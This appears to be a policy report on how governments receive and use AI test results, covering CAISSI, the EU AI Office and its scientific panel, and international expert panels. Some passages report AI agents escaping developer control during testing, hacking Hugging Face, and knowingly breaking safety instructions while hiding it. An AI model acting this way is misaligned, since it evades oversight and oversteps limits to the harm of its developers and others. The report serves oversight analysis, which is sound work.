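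Suppose testers ask 100 novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Of the 50 who have only the internet to help, 10 succeed, and of the 50 who also use an AI model, 20 succeed. The uplift, or increase in the success rate, is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. An official told only that AI "doubles the success rate" would not know how uncertain that estimate is. Good guidance could get every tester to report the interval.

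One of the centre's partnerships is with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. Under their agreement, the centre supports the evaluation of models for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use AI. The GSA already has to decide which models to accept, and it can use the test results to do so.

### Who receives the results

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had written to both in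 June.

In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, so outsiders have to infer who might use the centre's findings.

| Possible user | What it could do with test results |
|---|---|
| NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Compare them with the classified cyber tests that decide which models the government covers |
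| Kratsios and Cairncross | Bring them into White House decisions, through the three officials |
| Super Intelligence Force | Use them to coordinate policy across agencies |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Draw on them for a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned |
| General Services Administration | Decide which models federal agencies can use |

Of the many readers listed, only the NSA and the General Services Administration face a decision that clearly depends on a test. The Super Intelligence Force could become the most important reader, because it can ask several agencies to act at once. But its brief is broad, so it could also receive every report and have no particular use for any of them.

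### Independence or influence

Critics of the new reporting line told the Associated Press that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being near the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The American intelligence agencies' prediction market, which had thousands of users but no senior customer, illustrates the case for moving CAISSI's staff closer to decision-makers. A White House official gave a similar reason for the move, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the staff nearer to decisions. The case that the move would bring more money is weaker, because Congress sets the centre's budget and the White House would have to request an increase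 and persuade Congress to approve it.

Bruce Bimber's view that OTA stayed neutral because it had many masters supports the critics, since CAISSI has been moving towards having only one. But much of the centre's independence had gone before the autumn, so the new arrangement mostly makes existing influence easier to see. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed a director in April and restricted the centre's reports in June. A Commerce official also told The Information that six months before the move, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

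Testers can still speak frankly when they work near the head of government. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July, and four months later its directors' blunt letter to the prime minister was public within a day. A published CAISSI report that embarrassed a leading American company would be the best evidence that the White House's involvement had not compromised the centre. So far CAISSI has published no such report under its new name.

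### The bill in Congress

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice its present budget.

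Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. At OTA's old cost per person, $20 million would pay for about 90 staff and $100 million for more than 400. The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

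The law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, but it would not guarantee funding. An authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend, and the appropriations committees decide each year what the centre gets. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, for example, although the office still exists in law.

After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In September, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Congress was focused on other matters. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Obernolte has also put the same provisions into a draft AI framework with the Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft would override many state AI laws, which is much more controversial than a testing centre, so the centre's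 legal status could depend on the dispute over state laws.

### From a test to a hospital

If CAISSI's staff tested an unreleased American model and found that it could take control of 12 of 20 simulated hospital networks, their skill would give the government only a sound measurement, with the token limit and the uncertainty stated.

They would then need someone to approve a warning. An acting director with an agency to run might take weeks to deal with it, and a director who expected to leave might avoid a dispute with a company. If the White House did not want the report published, the centre would have no law to cite in reply. Hospital managers and most members of Congress would probably never hear of the result.

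The result could still be useful if it reached CISA privately. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their networks, and the June order already directs it to help rural hospitals get better security tools. A secret briefing is enough when only government staff need to act, but CISA can't give orders to private hospitals, so most hospitals would need a public warning as well.

The lack of a permanent director would be the easiest of these gaps to fill, because the Commerce Department can appoint one without Congress. The administration could also resume reports on American models on its own, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A law would take longer but would make both changes harder to undo. It would be most useful if it also required a named agency to answer each serious finding within a fixed time, as British ministers have to answer a committee's report within two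 months.

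## Expert panels that serve many governments

Few governments can afford a testing centre even as small as CAISSI, so most depend on experts they share with other countries. The European Union has an enforcement office and a scientific panel that can formally warn the office about a model. The *International AI Safety Report* and a new United Nations panel review the evidence for every government, and the testing institutes compare methods through an international network. A small health ministry can learn from these experts, at almost no cost, how good AI has become at hacking, but they don't know which of its hospitals still run old equipment.

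### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power, which AISI lacks, to demand documents, get access to models and evaluate them, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover.

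After Anthropic announced Mythos, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. Even the higher figure is less than half of AISI's technical staff, and the Office has to check companies on behalf of 27 countries.

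The shortage matters because much of the law depends on developers' own reports. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the strictest rules, if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A developer that understated the figure could keep a model out of that category unless the Office noticed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including companies' evaluation results.

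### What a formal alert requires

The European Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whom it appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience. Members must publish their interests and can't work for an AI provider during their term, although former employees can serve. Most work in universities. The Commission's published list includes at least one national of every EU member state.

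Before the panel had any members, Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, was already calling it one of Europe's most influential bodies in digital policy. Its main formal power is the "qualified alert". The legal grounds are in the European Commission's *Article 90*, and the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). An alert goes through these stages:

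1. Panel members have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. They write down the facts, their reasons and a point of contact at the company. They may add evidence they gathered themselves.
3. A majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of the 60 members, votes for the alert, and the panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel.
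4. The Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only when the panel has supplied it.
5. The Office either closes the alert or, after informing the board that represents the member states, uses its powers. It can demand information, evaluate the model or ask the company to take corrective measures.
6. If the Office acts, the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise the Commission.

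The Office therefore has to consider an alert by a deadline, but it doesn't have to do anything about the model. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses a panel request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert. Requiring a short written explanation would make it harder for the Office to ignore a warning for political reasons.

Getting evidence for an alert may be difficult. A panel member working on a task can ask the Office to demand documents from a company, but only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Office can refuse. If it agrees, no more than three panel members may read what the company sends. At least 28 of the 31 members needed to approve an alert based on those documents would therefore have to trust their colleagues' account.

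### No public alert so far

No alert had become public by early December 2026, four months after the enforcement powers began. The European Commission's 25 November account of the panel's work, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson says the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. A confidential alert remains possible, because the rules don't clearly require the panel to publish alerts.

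The panel has also influenced enforcement by contributing questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies have a legal duty to answer. Its members did this after a special meeting on 9 October about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. The companies had to describe every case in which a model broke out of its test environment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result.

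The Office would have learned little from an alert about those incidents, since the companies had already disclosed them. Alerts will be more useful when a panel member learns of a danger first, for example if a university team finds that a downloadable model can break into hospital networks. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began, but the panel had no members for the first ten months of that period.

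The technical evidence won't settle whether the Commission can punish the companies. The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, perhaps on the grounds that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

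For a small member state, being able to request the panel's help may matter more than alerts. The national authorities that check AI products can send requests to the AI Office, which must answer within two weeks. Each accepted request gets a team of three panel members. If all 27 countries had one accepted request open at once, they would need to fill 81 assignments from a panel of 60 people, most of whom have other jobs. The help is limited to enforcing the Act, so a health ministry couldn't use it to plan its hospitals' defences.

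### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific review of advanced AI. Britain commissioned it, and its secretariat works inside AISI, according to the think tank IISD. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the work. The governments' nominees can point out errors in drafts or argue for a different emphasis, but governments can't remove findings they dislike.

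The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expresses uncertainty mostly in words. It distinguishes well-supported findings from gaps in the evidence and describes several paths to 2030, in which progress slows, continues or speeds up sharply because AI helps with AI research. It doesn't give odds for each path, so a ministry that needs a probability for its budget has the same difficulty as with the GO-Science scenarios.

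Bengio's team published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, the team also issued two shorter updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards that November. At METR's latest growth rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so an update after six months would reduce the growth a reader had missed to about threefold.

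There is little public evidence of ministries using the report to make decisions. According to the press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the findings would inform discussions at that month's AI summit in India. Australia's industry department summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on its website and names the Australian adviser, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The department therefore had the report and thought its readers should know about it. It may also have learned from the report in ways that left no public trace.

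The report's form partly explains the lack of visible decisions. It supports general practices, such as using several safeguards at once and reporting incidents, but the Australian department notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. This helps the report keep the trust of governments that disagree about regulation, but each ministry has to work out what the findings mean for its own rules and budget.

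### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), come from all five UN regional groups. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The wide membership should make the panel more legitimate in countries that had no nominee for Bengio's other report. But the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, voted against appointing the members.

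The panel released its first output, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive one will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The co-chairs described the preliminary report as a common baseline for all governments, including the many that develop no AI themselves, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. Governments began discussing it at a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 July, so delegations had five days to read it. A large foreign ministry could divide the chapters among its specialists, but a two-person delegation probably read only the summary before arriving.

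The panel's next publication, issued on 21 September, was a quicker and narrower brief on the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the brief's main findings. Three conditions had come together in a real system: an agent with a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it. The panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with stronger agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

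Officials could draw different lessons from the same incident. Narayan had already attributed the summer's incidents to lapses in existing good practice. The panel agreed that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A ministry persuaded by Narayan would enforce its existing security advice, while one persuaded by the panel would also limit what agents may do in hospitals, however good the security. Officials who read only one of the two documents might not realise they had this choice.

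A minister might also mistake agreement between the expert bodies for independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU's scientific panel. The three bodies also rely on much of the same published research, so an error in a widely used measurement could appear in all their work.

### Should governments approve the text?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. Its scientists write long reports and revise them after rounds of comments from experts and governments. Delegates from its 195 member governments then have to agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. The scientists attend these sessions and can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

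| Body | Governments' control over the text | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | None | Contributed questions for companies within weeks of its October meeting |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Nominees comment and the writers decide | About once a year, with shorter updates |
| UN panel | None | A brief two months after an incident |
| IPCC | Governments approve the summary line by line | A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years |

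Line-by-line approval makes the science harder to dismiss, because a government that has accepted a sentence can't easily call it foreign propaganda later. But governments can still resist a report after approving it. The IPCC's member governments approved a report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, and that December the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming it.

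Approval is only part of the delay. Drafting and review of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change began about three years before publication. The cutoff for new research was the end of January, the approval session took two weeks, and the report came out in August. A panel on AI that copied everything except the approval session would therefore still be far too slow.

Governments would find it especially hard to negotiate findings about particular AI models, since the United States and China would each have a reason to soften sentences about its own companies. Governments could instead approve the parts that change slowly, such as the definition of a serious incident, and let scientists publish measurements without approval. They could also agree on a scale of probabilities for words such as "likely". The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while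 American intelligence reports also use it for an event with a 60% chance. AI panels could publish such a scale without any government's approval.

### Reports that officials can read

The international network of AI safety institutes offers help on how to test models. Ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Singapore and Kenya, launched it in November 2024. Members run joint tests, which can show whether two institutes get different scores from the same model because they set it up differently. They have also agreed that policymakers who aren't specialists should be able to understand evaluation reports.

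Removing jargon is only part of that job. A test report might state that a model "achieved 60% on 20 cyber ranges at 50 million tokens". A readable version would keep the conditions and explain them:

With about $500 of computing for each attempt, the model took control of 12 of 20 simulated hospital networks that nobody was defending. The model was still improving when the money ran out, so a criminal with a larger budget would probably do better.

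Twenty simulated networks is also a small sample. If they were chosen at random, 12 successes would mean the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and a good report would include that range. Even an official who understands all this may not know what to do, because the right response depends on the country's own hospitals.

### What a small ministry still needs

UN India's *AI explained* acknowledges that countries also need their own technical expertise and institutions. In early 2020, for example, Northern Ireland's ministers had SAGE's papers but nobody to interpret them.

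When a small country's health ministry receives the readable test report above, it first needs someone who can judge whether the result matters and notice if a newer one has replaced it. That person needn't know how to run an evaluation but should understand the questions about time horizons earlier in this report. Relying on one person is risky because the ministry would have to start again if they left. A small country could employ two or three people centrally to serve every ministry, which would also let them follow the shared reports more thoroughly.

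The ministry also needs facts about its own system that no international panel collects. If seven of the 12 hospitals keep patient records on the same network as their internet-connected scanners, a general warning about AI hacking means there is work to do at those seven. Hospital technical staff probably know this already, but someone has to ask them and keep the list up to date.

Governments benefit from having an outside expert to consult. Zhu could explain to Australian officials why the safety report states a finding cautiously. A Maltese ministry could ask Jean Gové, Malta's member of the EU's scientific panel, to explain the panel's published opinions, although members are not allowed to share confidential information or speak for their governments. Countries with no one on these bodies would have to rely on a neighbour's expert or a local university.

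Finally, the ministry needs to schedule time to use the finding. The safety report came out in February 2026, and a ministry that settles its budget in September could set aside a day in June to compare the latest edition and any later updates with its list of hospitals. Its staff would then ask the minister one question, such as whether to separate the records at the seven hospitals this year or next.

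Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries, have called for a new international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. A monitoring body with access to companies' unreleased models could find dangers that today's panels would miss because they rely mainly on published evidence. To act on its warnings, a small ministry would still need its own staff to read them and its own list of hospitals.
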